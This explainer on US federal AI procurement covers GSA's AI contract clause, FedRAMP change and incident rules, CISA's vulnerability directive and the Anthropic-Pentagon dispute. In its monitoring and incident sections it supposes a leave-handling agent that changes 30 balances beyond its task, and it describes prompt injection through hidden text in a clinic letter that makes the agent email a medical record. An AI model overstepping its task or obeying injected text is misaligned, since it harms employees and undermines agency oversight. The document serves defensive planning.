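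An agency can state these duties precisely, but it has trouble checking whether the vendor meets them. If a vendor secretly trained its next model on agency emails, the agency would probably see no difference in the service. It would have to rely on audits, a whistleblower, or the vendor's fear of losing federal business. Accuracy is easier to check, since any employee can see a wrong answer from the chatbot, but it is hard to write a contract term that rules out wrong answers.

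### Suppliers behind the contractor

The company that signs the contract often does not make the model. For example, a reseller might sell an agency a chatbot that handles employee leave. A software firm may have built the chatbot on a developer's model, and it may run in another company's cloud. In March, GSA proposed making the reseller responsible for all of these companies. The June draft instead defined four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), gave each its own duties, and required the contractor to pass those duties on.

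The Coalition objected that many contractors cannot make model developers comply. A reseller with a few hundred government customers has little power to change a large developer's standard terms. The reseller may also be unable to find out whether the developer has adapted the model to satisfy a foreign government's rules, although the June draft required contractors to report this within 30 days of the award. The Coalition asked for contractors to be protected from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate.

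Open-weight models made it harder to assign responsibility. Anyone can download one and run it on their own servers, so its publisher may never learn that an agency is using it. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Nvidia thought the June draft would exclude such publishers from government work because they could not meet obligations toward a customer they had no relationship with. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to issue it. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called the duties for open-weight developers unworkable, though it welcomed other changes in the June draft.

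GSA answered most of these objections by changing the clause so that its duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. A publisher that receives no government data therefore has no duties under the clause. The contractor remains responsible for following the clause but only has to use "best efforts" when vetting subcontractors. It can show compliance through its subcontracts, written statements from suppliers, and records of its own checks.

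Contractors also do not have to pass on the rules about foreign control for "fully open" models, whose code, training data and weights are all published. The exception does not cover open-weight models. This distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can inspect how a fully open model was trained, while weights alone reveal little about what a developer built into them. But nobody can predict how a model will behave by reading its training data, so the exception should not reassure an agency much about security.

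### What "reasonable efforts" can enforce

Suppose the human resources office finds that its chatbot answers one leave question in ten incorrectly. Under the current clause, the vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. A 10% error rate would not by itself breach the clause. The agency would have to show that the vendor did less than it reasonably could have, and most of the evidence is in the vendor's files. The agency can request documents about testing methods, but the June draft, at least, let contractors withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets.

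A stricter promise would not necessarily be better. The March draft asked for "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June draft dropped this qualifier and required contractors to "ensure" that the model complied. Since every language model gives some false answers, every vendor would have been in breach, and an agency could have ended any vendor's contract at any time by citing a real mistake. ACT warned of this and added that small companies would raise their prices to cover the risk or avoid government contracts.

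Most of the language on neutrality has since been removed. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Tillipman, who welcomed the changes and said they reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also welcomed the change but thought an administration could still read "reasonable efforts" broadly to put political pressure on a vendor.

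Cloud contracts already contain a promise that is much easier to enforce, called a service level. A vendor that guarantees 99.9% availability, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Either side can check the downtime in a log, and the contract sets the refund if the vendor misses the guarantee, regardless of how hard it tried to meet it.

An agency could write a similar accuracy target into its own order. For example, it could rerun the earlier 336-question test every quarter with new questions and allow up to 10 wrong answers. A chatbot with a true error rate of 2% would pass 92% of the time, while one with a true error rate of 5% would pass less than 5% of the time.

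If the penalty applies after a single failed quarter, a vendor whose chatbot really is wrong only 2% of the time has about a 28% chance of an undeserved penalty in a year, and would reasonably charge more to cover that risk. If the penalty applies only after two failures in a row, that chance falls to about 2%. A chatbot with a 5% error rate would still have at least a 90% chance of failing both of the first two quarters.

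The parties also have to agree on which mistakes the vendor is responsible for. If the agency forgets to upload the new leave handbook, the chatbot will repeat the old rules and the vendor will rightly refuse to pay. The contract should specify which documents the chatbot should rely on and who updates them. A target based on ordinary questions doesn't protect against prompt injection, so the contract can also require access limits like those on the leave agent.

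### Testing, suspension and the 25% cap

The current clause lets agencies collect such evidence by running their own automated tests on the product "as deployed and configured" for government users. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy this condition. Testing the product itself matters because the same model can score very differently with different settings, as the results for Gemini 4 Carbon showed. Zava also notes that the contractor owes only its best efforts to provide the tools for these tests, so an agency should try out the testing connection during a pilot.

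The government may test for bias, safety problems and "unsolicited ideological content" as well as accuracy. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what the last term meant, and worried that officials could use it to exclude a vendor whose content they disliked.

GSA's drafts also allowed the government to keep its test questions secret. ACT accepted that there is good reason for this, since a vendor that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. But it objected that a company might learn how the government had tested its model only when the government was about to end the contract. ACT proposed that agencies describe their benchmarks in general terms when they sign the contract and give vendors a fixed period to correct failures. This seems reasonable, since vendors can know what the tests cover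 and what standard they must meet without seeing the questions.

For AI agents, the clause requires a summary of the steps the system recorded between a request and its result, such as which sources it searched. GSA added that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It can show that an agent opened a clinic's letter before it proposed restoring eight days of leave, but not whether the hidden text in the letter caused the proposal.

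Suspension is the easiest of these rights to use. The government can suspend use of the model at any time and no longer needs a performance problem as grounds. However, an agency that has moved its help desk staff to other jobs may be unable to switch the chatbot off for more than an afternoon. The order should also state whether the agency keeps paying during a suspension, because otherwise the vendor loses little by delaying a repair.

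Decommissioning costs are what the agency spends to remove a system, such as the cost of moving records and disconnecting the system from other software. The March draft made the vendor liable for all reasonable costs if the agency ended the contract because the model violated the unbiased AI principles. Companies disliked the unlimited liability, so GSA added a cap in June and let each contracting officer fill in the percentage. GSA also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem. The cap is now 25% of the affected order. If an agency spends $900,000 removing a chatbot bought under a $2 million order, it can recover at most $500,000.

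### The European model clauses

Public bodies in the European Union can also use voluntary model contract clauses when they buy AI. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, building on earlier work by the city of Amsterdam. One version is for systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and a lighter one is for other AI.

The full version follows the structure of the AI Act. The supplier must run a risk management process, document the system and its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and security. The public body can audit the supplier and ask it to help explain how the system contributed to a decision about a particular person. GSA's clause has nothing quite like this duty to help explain decisions, which would matter a good deal to someone whose benefit claim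 was refused.

The European clauses have annexes in which the buyer and the supplier describe the system's intended purpose and the measures that will make it accurate enough. These annexes are the obvious place for a city to put the 336-question test, although a busy official can also fill them in with meaningless statements. GSA's clause has no equivalent section to fill in, so an American agency has to think of adding an accuracy target itself.

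The European clauses cover the consequences of failure in much less detail. They leave payment, liability and most other commercial terms to the main contract, so they have no counterpart to GSA's decommissioning cap. A public body that attached them to a weak contract would have few ways to enforce the many duties they place on the supplier.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

These terms all concern what the vendor owes the government, but vendors also set terms for their customers. In early 2026, the Defense Department refused to accept Anthropic's terms.

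The department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to support most military work but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law does not yet account for how much AI can reveal about people by combining scattered data. The department replied that Congress and the military, not a private company, decide how the armed forces may act, and that it could not depend on a supplier that might object during an operation.

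Neither side gave way. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic asked a federal appeals court to review its treatment. ACT filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March. The company is still interested in civilian agencies despite the dispute, since some of its products were going through FedRAMP's 20x process in early November.

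The department is right that a vendor's usage policy is a poor way to decide how a democracy fights wars, especially as the vendor can usually rewrite the policy at will. But under an "all lawful purposes" term, the vendor agrees to uses that nobody has described or tested. An official who authorizes a model for summarizing reports has evidence about that use, but that evidence doesn't show whether the model can choose a target.

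GSA's March draft, released soon afterward, would have brought much the same demand into civilian contracts. It gave the government an irrevocable license for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". It did not require vendors to retrain their models, which learn many of their refusals in training, so the rule would mainly have affected the filters and instructions that vendors add around a model. Those filters and instructions also help stop attackers, and GSA's own testers found that Grok's problems were worst without them.

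In June, GSA limited the license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. Lawyers disagreed about whether the ban on refusals remained. Pullin and colleagues reported that GSA had removed it, while Letson and colleagues listed it among the remaining terms. An agency or vendor concerned about refusals should check the wording in its own contract.

Limiting the license to a described purpose is better for assurance because the authorizing official, the testers and the vendor can all work from the same description. The agency and the vendor also discover disagreements, such as a planned chatbot use that the vendor forbids, before the agency depends on the system.

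### Near-free offers and the cost of leaving

GSA's OneGov program negotiates discounts for the whole government, such as Perplexity for 25 cents and Grok for 42 cents. These discounts have end dates. Those from (US)AI, a Maryland company whose name is easily confused with that of GSA's USAi platform, run until September 30, 2028, according to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, October 2026).

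A low price lets an agency try a product before committing much money, which is useful when nobody knows how well it will work, but the agency may find it expensive to leave when the contract comes up for renewal. Suppose an agency gives a nearly free chatbot to 5,000 employees, and at renewal the vendor asks for $20 per employee per month, or $1.2 million a year. By then, staff have written hundreds of instructions that suit this model, and programmers have connected it to the leave records. If switching to a competitor would cost $800,000 in new connections, tests and training, the vendor can charge almost $800,000 more than the competitor in the first year, and the agency still wouldn't save money that year by switching.

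A near-free price also weakens the contract, because some remedies depend on the price of the order. A refund of 10% for poor accuracy is worth about four cents on a 42-cent order. The cap on decommissioning costs would be about ten cents, even if the agency spent $900,000 removing the product. The agency still keeps its rights to test, suspend and leave. An agency that accepts such an offer could ask for penalties fixed in dollars, although a vendor that is charging almost nothing may well refuse.

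The March draft contained strong terms against dependence on one supplier, and Letson and colleagues found that the requirements on moving data remained in June. Vendors had to let agencies export their documents, conversations and other content in open formats that another system could read. This would save the human resources office from copying its leave handbook and old conversations by hand.

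Moving a chatbot's exported files to a new vendor does not reproduce its behavior. A different model may misread instructions that the old one followed well, so the agency has to test everything again. Some of the exported data is also useless elsewhere. Many chatbots search documents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage, and a new vendor's software usually has to calculate its own. The agency's test questions and agreed answers are the most valuable thing to keep, because it can put the same questions to any competitor's chatbot and compare the results.

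More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in a July letter that open-weight models help customers avoid being tied to one provider. Many of the signatories sell such models or the chips and services to run them, but the argument is sound. An agency that has downloaded a model can keep running it after the publisher stops supporting it, and can hire a different company to operate it. The agency then has to pay for the computers and find people who can maintain the system, which many agencies would find harder than renewing a subscription.

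The current GSA clause requires the vendor to permanently delete government data at the end of a contract and to document the deletion in writing. This includes copies, backups, and "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". It is safer for the agency to load its export into the new system and run the test questions there before telling the old vendor to delete its copy. If the vendor deletes everything on the last day of the contract and the agency later finds that its export was incomplete, nobody can recover the missing conversations.

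## Changes to the model after approval

Vendors often replace a chatbot's model during a contract. According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. The retiring version has the date September 29, 2025 in its name, which suggests it will have been available for about 14 months. A three-year authorization signed on that date for a system built on this version would expire 22 months after the model's retirement.

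The approval would have rested on evidence about the version the agency tested. When a vendor updates payroll software, it can list what it changed, and a tester can concentrate on those parts. A vendor that replaces a language model cannot list which answers will change, because the new model calculates every answer from different parameters. Answers can also change when the model stays the same, for example if the vendor adds a filter or lowers a reasoning setting. America.gov's chatbot began refusing political questions within hours of its launch.

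### How FedRAMP sorts changes

Providers of certified cloud services have to decide whether each change is a "significant change", meaning one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets the order of the checks that follow. For a significant change, the provider checks whether it would move the service to another certification class, then whether it is routine and recurring, and then whether it is transformative. Any other significant change is adaptive.

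| Type of change | An example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Change of class | Moving a service from Class C to Class D | New assessment, outside the notice rules |
| Routine recurring | Normal patches, performance tuning | None |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects federal customer data in a different way | Initial plans 30 business days before the start and final plans 10 business days before; further notices within 5 business days of finishing and of completing the checks |
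| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |

An agency hears about a transformative change at least six weeks ahead, which leaves time to run a test or object. It may not hear about an adaptive change until two weeks after the provider finishes it.

In both AI examples, the type of change depends on what happens to the data. Suppose the vendor of the leave chatbot adds a new model on the same servers and makes it the default, and the new model gets the carry-over limit wrong. The change still looks adaptive, because the agency's records haven't moved anywhere new. If the vendor keeps the old model but starts training on employees' questions, the change is transformative, even if the answers stay the same for now. Classifying changes this way makes sense for protecting confidential records,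 but it gives an agency no early warning that the answers are about to get worse.

A provider could still treat a risky new model as transformative, because one of FedRAMP's tests is whether a change alters the service's risk profile, but the provider makes that judgment. Under FedRAMP's May 2025 draft guidance, *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, the provider was "solely responsible" for classifying a change and did not have to consult an assessor about adaptive ones. FedRAMP expected the vast majority of significant changes to be adaptive. Under the 2026 rule, providers must keep records of how they classified each change and show them to FedRAMP on request, but they need not include them in the package that agencies read.

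Providers might make some changes to a model's behavior without giving notice. FedRAMP's examples of routine changes include "changing or tuning performance configurations". FedRAMP was probably referring to servers, but a provider could use the same words to describe lowering a model's reasoning setting to save money. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon became much less reliable with less reasoning.

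When a provider sends a notice, it must give the reason for the change, the effect on customers, a plan for checking the affected security requirements, and a copy of its impact analysis. After an adaptive change, it must also summarize any new risks it found. It does not have to report how often the new model answers correctly.

The rule covers Classes B to D. It has applied to new 20x certificates since July 4, 2026, and applies to existing certificates from January 1, 2027. For existing certificates, Rev5 services have a grace period until June 1, and 20x services have one until their next independent assessment.

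### When the seven-day clock starts

GSA's contract clause deals more directly with the model's answers. Under the version in force since October, a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model's output more biased, weakens its guardrails, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. Zava reads the clause as starting the seven days when the contractor identifies the change. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects the contractor found.

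If the reporting period starts when a contractor identifies a decline, a contractor with worse testing would have more time to report. A contractor that tests a new model before release might identify a decline on the first day, while one that checks only whether the service is running might take a month. A reseller that does not run the model may learn of a decline only when customers complain.

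The contractor also chooses how to measure the change and makes the first judgment about whether it is "material". Suppose a new model answers more questions correctly overall but does worse on questions about leave for part-time staff. The contractor may honestly believe that it has nothing to report. The human resources office would disagree, but it would need test results to make its case. An agency that finds a decline itself should send the results to the contractor in writing, because the contractor would then find it hard to argue that it had not identified the change.

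GSA's June draft required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Neither Zava nor Will mentions this requirement in accounts of the current clause, so an agency that wants advance notice should check its contract and add the term if necessary. The current clause does take precedence over a vendor's standard terms where they conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

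### What a few days' delay costs

Suppose a public chatbot answers 20,000 questions a day and gets 2% of them, or 400, wrong. If the vendor switches models and the error rate rises to 3%, the chatbot will give 200 more wrong answers a day.

| What happens | Days before the agency hears | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor finds the decline at once and uses all seven days to report it | 7 | 1,400 |
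| The provider sends FedRAMP's notice of an adaptive change on the last permitted day | 14 | 2,800 |
| The contractor takes three weeks to find the decline, then uses all seven days | 28 | 5,600 |

The 14 days assume that no public holiday falls within the ten business days. The agency would then learn that the model had changed, but might not know that the answers had become worse. The chatbot would give another 200 extra wrong answers for each day the agency took to confirm the problem and act on it.

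This decline is a 50% increase in mistakes, but a vendor could describe it as a minor fall in accuracy, from 98% to 97%. The agency can avoid a dispute over this by defining "material" in its order, for instance as a rise of one percentage point in the error rate on an agreed test.

The agreed test would have to be large. The 336-question test that allows 10 wrong answers was designed to reject a chatbot with a 5% error rate. If an agency reran it after this change, a chatbot with a 3% error rate would pass about 57% of the time.

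### Comparing the old model with the new one

The agency can detect a small decline more efficiently by asking both versions the same questions. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better.

Suppose the agency asks both models the same 2,000 questions. The old model gets 40 wrong and the new one gets 60 wrong, with 20 mistakes in common. The new model has fixed 20 of the old model's mistakes and made 40 new ones. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur less than 1% of the time. The agency can be fairly confident that the decline is real, and it has 40 new mistakes to show the vendor.

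At two minutes per answer, scoring the new model's 2,000 answers takes about 67 hours, or more than eight working days for one specialist. Scoring the old model's answers takes just as long if nobody has scored them before. An agency could use a smaller test for minor updates, but it might then miss a decline of one percentage point.

The agency also needs access to the old and new models at the same time. According to Zava, GSA's clause requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to provide the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The same periods appeared in the June draft, which the law firm PilieroMazza described as far less burdensome than its predecessor. Fifteen calendar days include about 11 working days, barely enough for one specialist to score one set of answers. Zava recommends asking when the period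 starts and which connection the customer should use for its tests.

A contractor that depends on another company's model may be unable to promise even this much time. If that company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days of receiving it and use its best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. An agency using the retiring version of Sonnet 4.5 could have lost a week of the 61 days' notice while waiting for the contractor to pass it on. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals tools, which developers use to test models, to shut down the same day that Sonnet version retired. Zava therefore advises checking the retirement dates of testing tools as well as models. An agency that keeps its questions, agreed answers and scores in ordinary files can move to other tools more easily.

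### Fixed versions, staged release and rollback

Many developers let customers request a dated version of a model by name and keep using it until the developer retires it, which engineers call pinning. Pinning gives the agency time to test a replacement and makes problems easier to investigate, because the model was the same before and after an error appeared. The agency also has to record the instructions, filters, settings and documents around the model, because they affect the answers and can change even when the model is pinned. A vendor of a finished chat product may not let customers keep any of these from changing.

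With a staged release, the agency sends a small share of questions to the new model before moving everyone to it. If 5% of the 20,000 daily questions go to the new model, a one-point rise in its error rate produces 10 extra wrong answers a day instead of 200. Specialists can score a random sample of the 1,000 real answers the new model gives each day. The agency may have to pay to run two models, and two people who ask the same question may get different advice during the trial. Such differences are tolerable for a drafting assistant but harder to defend for a benefits chatbot. For the chatbot, the agency would do better to have the new model draft answers without sending them to anyone.

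Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one turns out to be worse. This works only if the vendor keeps the old model running, so the order should specify how long the vendor must do so, who can demand a rollback, and how quickly the vendor must carry it out. If the agency in the example can roll back within a day of confirming a decline, it limits the additional harm to about 200 wrong answers. Rollback doesn't correct the wrong answers people have already received. To find and correct those, the agency needs a record of which version produced each answer.

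The rules that FedRAMP is replacing gave agencies stronger rights over such changes. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* required an authorizing official to approve both adaptive and transformative changes in advance, including the addition of a model. An assessor tested the service afterward, and if the official found the result unacceptable, the provider had to fix the problem or return to the previous version. The official judged the effect on security, so he or she could still have approved a less accurate model.

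### The case against freezing a version

FedRAMP had good reasons to give up prior approval. Its *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* argued in April 2025 that the old process was a "devastating bottleneck" that raised costs, slowed the adoption of new features and made cloud services less secure by obstructing improvements. It also argued that no single agency should be able to block an improvement to a service that others share.

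Security is a particularly strong reason to update language models, since newer ones have tended to resist prompt injection better. A provider that discovers a serious flaw during an incident should not have to wait six weeks to repair it. FedRAMP's current rule lets providers make any significant change in an emergency and supply the notices and assessment afterward.

Freezing a model version only postpones the change. An agency that freezes a model until the vendor retires it has to move to a much newer one by the vendor's deadline, with instructions and tests written for the old model. Smaller updates along the way would have spread out this work and made it easier to trace each new mistake to a particular change.

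These are good reasons not to let an agency stop an update for everyone or refuse updates for long, but they don't justify telling it about a new model only after the switch. FedRAMP's 2025 draft offered a compromise for transformative changes. Under the draft, providers were supposed to keep agencies out of a change automatically where possible and appropriate, and had to include a rollback plan in their advance notice. The 2026 rule requires neither. An agency can still ask for both in its contract, and a vendor that already supports dated versions should be able to provide them at little cost.

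The authorizing official can also decide in advance which changes need a new signature. NIST's guidance, which FedRAMP quotes, lets organizations set their own criteria for a significant change, and generally calls for a new authorization when an event raises the risk above the level the official accepted. For the leave agent, the official could allow the system owner to install security fixes immediately, and to adopt a new model after a comparison test shows that errors rise by less than one percentage point. The official would still decide whether to accept a larger rise, or to let the agent read more records or change leave balances without a specialist's approval.

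## Monitoring, security flaws and incident reports

An AI system can start causing harm even when nobody has changed it, because attackers find new ways to manipulate the model and staff start asking it about subjects nobody tested. The agency and the vendor therefore have to keep monitoring the system after the authorizing official has approved it.

### What to watch

The logs of the database and the mail server are especially useful for monitoring the agent that handles leave requests. If the database refuses 40 of the agent's requests for other employees' records in one morning, someone has probably hidden instructions in an email to the agent. The attack failed, but security staff should still find the email, because the attacker may try something else.

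Regular checks of the settings catch what FedRAMP calls drift, meaning changes from the state an assessor saw, such as a new program or an extra permission. Security staff also follow announcements of newly discovered flaws in the software around the model. Agencies mostly learn of wrong answers through complaints, since the log entry for a false statement about leave looks like the entry for a true one. Many wrong answers draw no complaint, so specialists need to keep scoring random samples of answers.

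The vendor monitors the cloud service itself. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a provider with a 20x certificate must check the state of its machines and software at least every seven days in Class B and every three days in Class C. Rev5 providers in Classes C and D must do so at least once a month. FedRAMP's older guidance concentrated on scanning for published software flaws, while the new rules cover any weakness in protection, including an out-of-date statement in the provider's security records. A provider must also treat a failure of its own detection process as a vulnerability. This is sensible, because a scanner that has stopped working finds no flaws, and the lack of findings can be mistaken for a lack of flaws.

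### The directive behind the new rules

These rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, almost six months earlier than FedRAMP had planned. FedRAMP moved the date because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the defense of civilian agencies' networks, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04) on June 10. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

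The directive sets deadlines using four yes-or-no questions about each flaw. Can someone reach the affected system from outside the agency's network? Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have already used? Can an attacker automate every step of the attack? Would a successful attacker gain total control of the system? CISA publishes answers to the last three, so the agency has to answer only the first. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for managing such flaws, explains how the 16 combinations of answers lead to five deadlines.

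| Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Attackers already use the flaw, and it gives them total control |
| 3 days | Certain other dangerous combinations, such as an exposed system with a flaw that gives total control through an automated attack |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalog, and several risky combinations outside it |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an internal system with a flaw that allows automated attacks but gives only partial control |
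| Next major upgrade | The answer to all four questions is no |

Tenable reports that at one large agency CISA put only 1% of flaws in the three-day category, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The directive calls for much faster fixes to a small share of flaws and lets agencies put off most of the rest. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one rose to 43 days.

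The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch. This gap matters for AI because CISA's method is built around individual, patchable flaws, so an agency could patch every server on time and still run a model that follows instructions hidden in an email.

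The directive binds agencies, but it binds contractors only if their contracts require it. It also directs agencies to review their contracts for necessary changes, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. FedRAMP spared agencies much of this work for certified cloud services. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that the monthly scans most Rev5 providers relied on were no longer sufficient. A provider that misses the December deadline can keep its certificate until March 7, 2027 under a corrective plan that includes notifying all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certificates of services that do not follow the rules.

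### How long a provider has to act

A provider that finds a vulnerability must judge whether an attacker could realistically exploit it, whether an attack could reach it from the internet, and how much an attack would harm agencies. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) rates that harm from N0 to N5. The table gives the deadlines for flaws that an attacker could exploit and reach from the internet.

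| Rating | Expected effect | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | Debilitating for more than one agency | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| N4 | Debilitating for one agency or disruptive for several | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| N3 | Disruptive for one agency | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| N2 | Narrow | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

A flaw's effect is debilitating if it stops most users from using the service or compromises most of the agencies' data. The effect is narrow if it interrupts some users' access for less than 12 hours or compromises very little data. Flaws that attackers are unlikely to exploit have longer deadlines, up to 192 days.

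Providers have more leeway than these deadlines suggest. Each deadline is counted from when the provider finishes evaluating the flaw, and a Class C provider has five days for the evaluation. A week can pass between the discovery of an N5 flaw and any reduction in the danger. To meet the deadline, the provider only has to lower the flaw's rating and can remove the flaw later. FedRAMP also says that providers "SHOULD" meet these deadlines, so they can miss one for a valid reason if they explain their decisions in their documentation. "SHOULD" also applies to CISA's dates for flaws that attackers already use. Providers "MUST", however, have a working process and report on it to agencies every month.

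These rules don't fit prompt injection well. FedRAMP treats a flaw as reachable from the internet if harmful input from outside can get to it, even when the affected machine has no internet connection. It gives SQL injection as an example, and an email with hidden instructions reaches the leave agent in much the same way. But a provider can stop counting a flaw as reachable once it blocks the harmful input. A Class C provider that installed an imperfect filter could argue that its deadline for an N4 flaw had grown from four days to eight.

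If a provider has not fully dealt with a flaw after 192 days, it must list the flaw as an "accepted vulnerability" and explain why. A candid provider might list prompt injection from the start. A provider that limits what the model can access might instead be able to show that the remaining risk is negligible, which FedRAMP counts as full mitigation.

FedRAMP suggests that agencies normally read about accepted vulnerabilities only if the provider rates their potential harm above N2, and then only when the provider adds a new one or the agency's own use changes. An official might therefore read about the chatbot's most important weakness only once, or never if the provider rated it N2. The provider may also not know that the agency has connected the chatbot to medical records, so the agency should make its own estimate of the harm.

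### Four cases under the legal definitions

FedRAMP takes its definitions of a vulnerability and an incident from federal law. A vulnerability is "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat the controls protecting confidentiality, integrity or availability from unauthorized harm. An incident is either an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," any of the three, or an actual or imminent violation of law, security policy or acceptable use policy.

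FedRAMP used to limit the word "incident" to events affecting agencies' data. It now uses the full legal meaning, but providers still only have to report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of data that an agency supplied.

| Case | A vulnerability? | An incident? | Must the provider report it to FedRAMP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful prompt injection | Yes | Usually | If agency data leaks or changes, or probably will |
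| Harmful wrong answer | No | Usually not | No |
| Weakened refusal | If the refusal protected data or systems | Not by itself | Only if agency data is likely to suffer |
| Agent exceeds its task | Perhaps | Yes, if it breaks a written policy | If agency data leaks or changes, or probably will |

Suppose a vendor's AI agent handles leave requests, and hidden text in a clinic's letter makes it email an employee's medical record to a stranger. This is clearly a reportable incident. If the mail server blocks the email, the model has still followed an attacker's instructions, but no record has leaked and the provider probably has nothing to report. Other agencies would still want to know about the attempt, because their mail servers might not block such an email. If the agency built the agent itself on a certified model service, the service's provider may never see the leak, so the agency's own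 staff have to detect it.

When the benefits chatbot wrongly told a mother she earned too much to qualify, no attacker was involved and no data was damaged. A lawyer might argue that turning away an eligible applicant violates the law and is therefore an incident, but the provider would still have nothing to report because the agency's data is intact. A leak of one employee's record would require a security report, but a persistent error could cause a thousand families to lose their benefits without producing one. To catch such errors, an agency needs its own register of harmful answers and someone responsible for finding and contacting the people who received them.

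Whether a weakened refusal counts as a vulnerability depends on what the refusal was protecting. If a chatbot starts giving out other applicants' details after an update, when it used to withhold them, the update has created a vulnerability. If it starts writing insults on request, the public may be offended, but nobody's data is at risk and neither definition applies. The seven-day notice in GSA's clause covers both examples if the decline is material. The seven-day duty does not apply if a user discovers a wording that has always defeated the refusal, because the contractor has changed nothing.

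The definitions are least clear about an agent that exceeds its task. Suppose the leave agent has permission to change balances directly. An employee asks it to check her balance, and it also changes 30 others that it flags as wrong. No attacker was involved and the agent's account had permission, so it is debatable whether the agent acted "without lawful authority". The question is much easier if the agency's security policy lists the tasks the agent may perform, because anything beyond them violates the policy and is therefore an incident. The authorizing official should insist on such a list. Instructions in the model's prompt are a poor substitute, because an agent that violates them has not clearly violated the policy.

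### Who has to be told, and how fast

FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) sets the deadline for a provider's first report, counted from when the provider identifies the incident as reportable.

| Rating | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 to N5 | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| N2 | 1 business day | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| N1 | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 hour |

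The provider emails FedRAMP, notifies the affected agencies through their own reporting procedures, and posts the report where customers can read it. It must treat the incident as N5 unless it promptly estimates a lower rating. It provides updates until the service has recovered, as often as every three hours in Class D, and then issues a final report. These rules already apply to new 20x certificates and will apply to existing certificates from January 1, 2027, with some grace periods.

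FedRAMP previously required providers to report every security incident within an hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so the new deadlines are stricter for Class D and more lenient for Class B. Providers no longer have to report an incident that had only the "potential" to harm data, and they announce outages on a status page instead.

The ratings mostly measure how many people an incident affects and how much data it exposes, so they may understate how serious it is for one person. For example, a leak of one employee's medical record would probably count as N2, which gives a Class C provider 24 hours to report it.

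GSA's clause also gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation to the contracting officer, such as training a model on agency records without permission, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the March draft was broader, requiring contractors to notify both CISA and the contracting officer within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident, send daily updates after that, and preserve the evidence for at least 90 days. The June draft still required notice of incidents within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup.

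An agency should check that its contract requires the vendor to report suspected incidents as well as violations, because an attacker can break into a vendor that has followed every rule. It should also arrange for the contracting officer to forward these reports to security staff immediately, since an urgent warning could otherwise be delayed while the officer is on vacation.

### A break-in over a weekend

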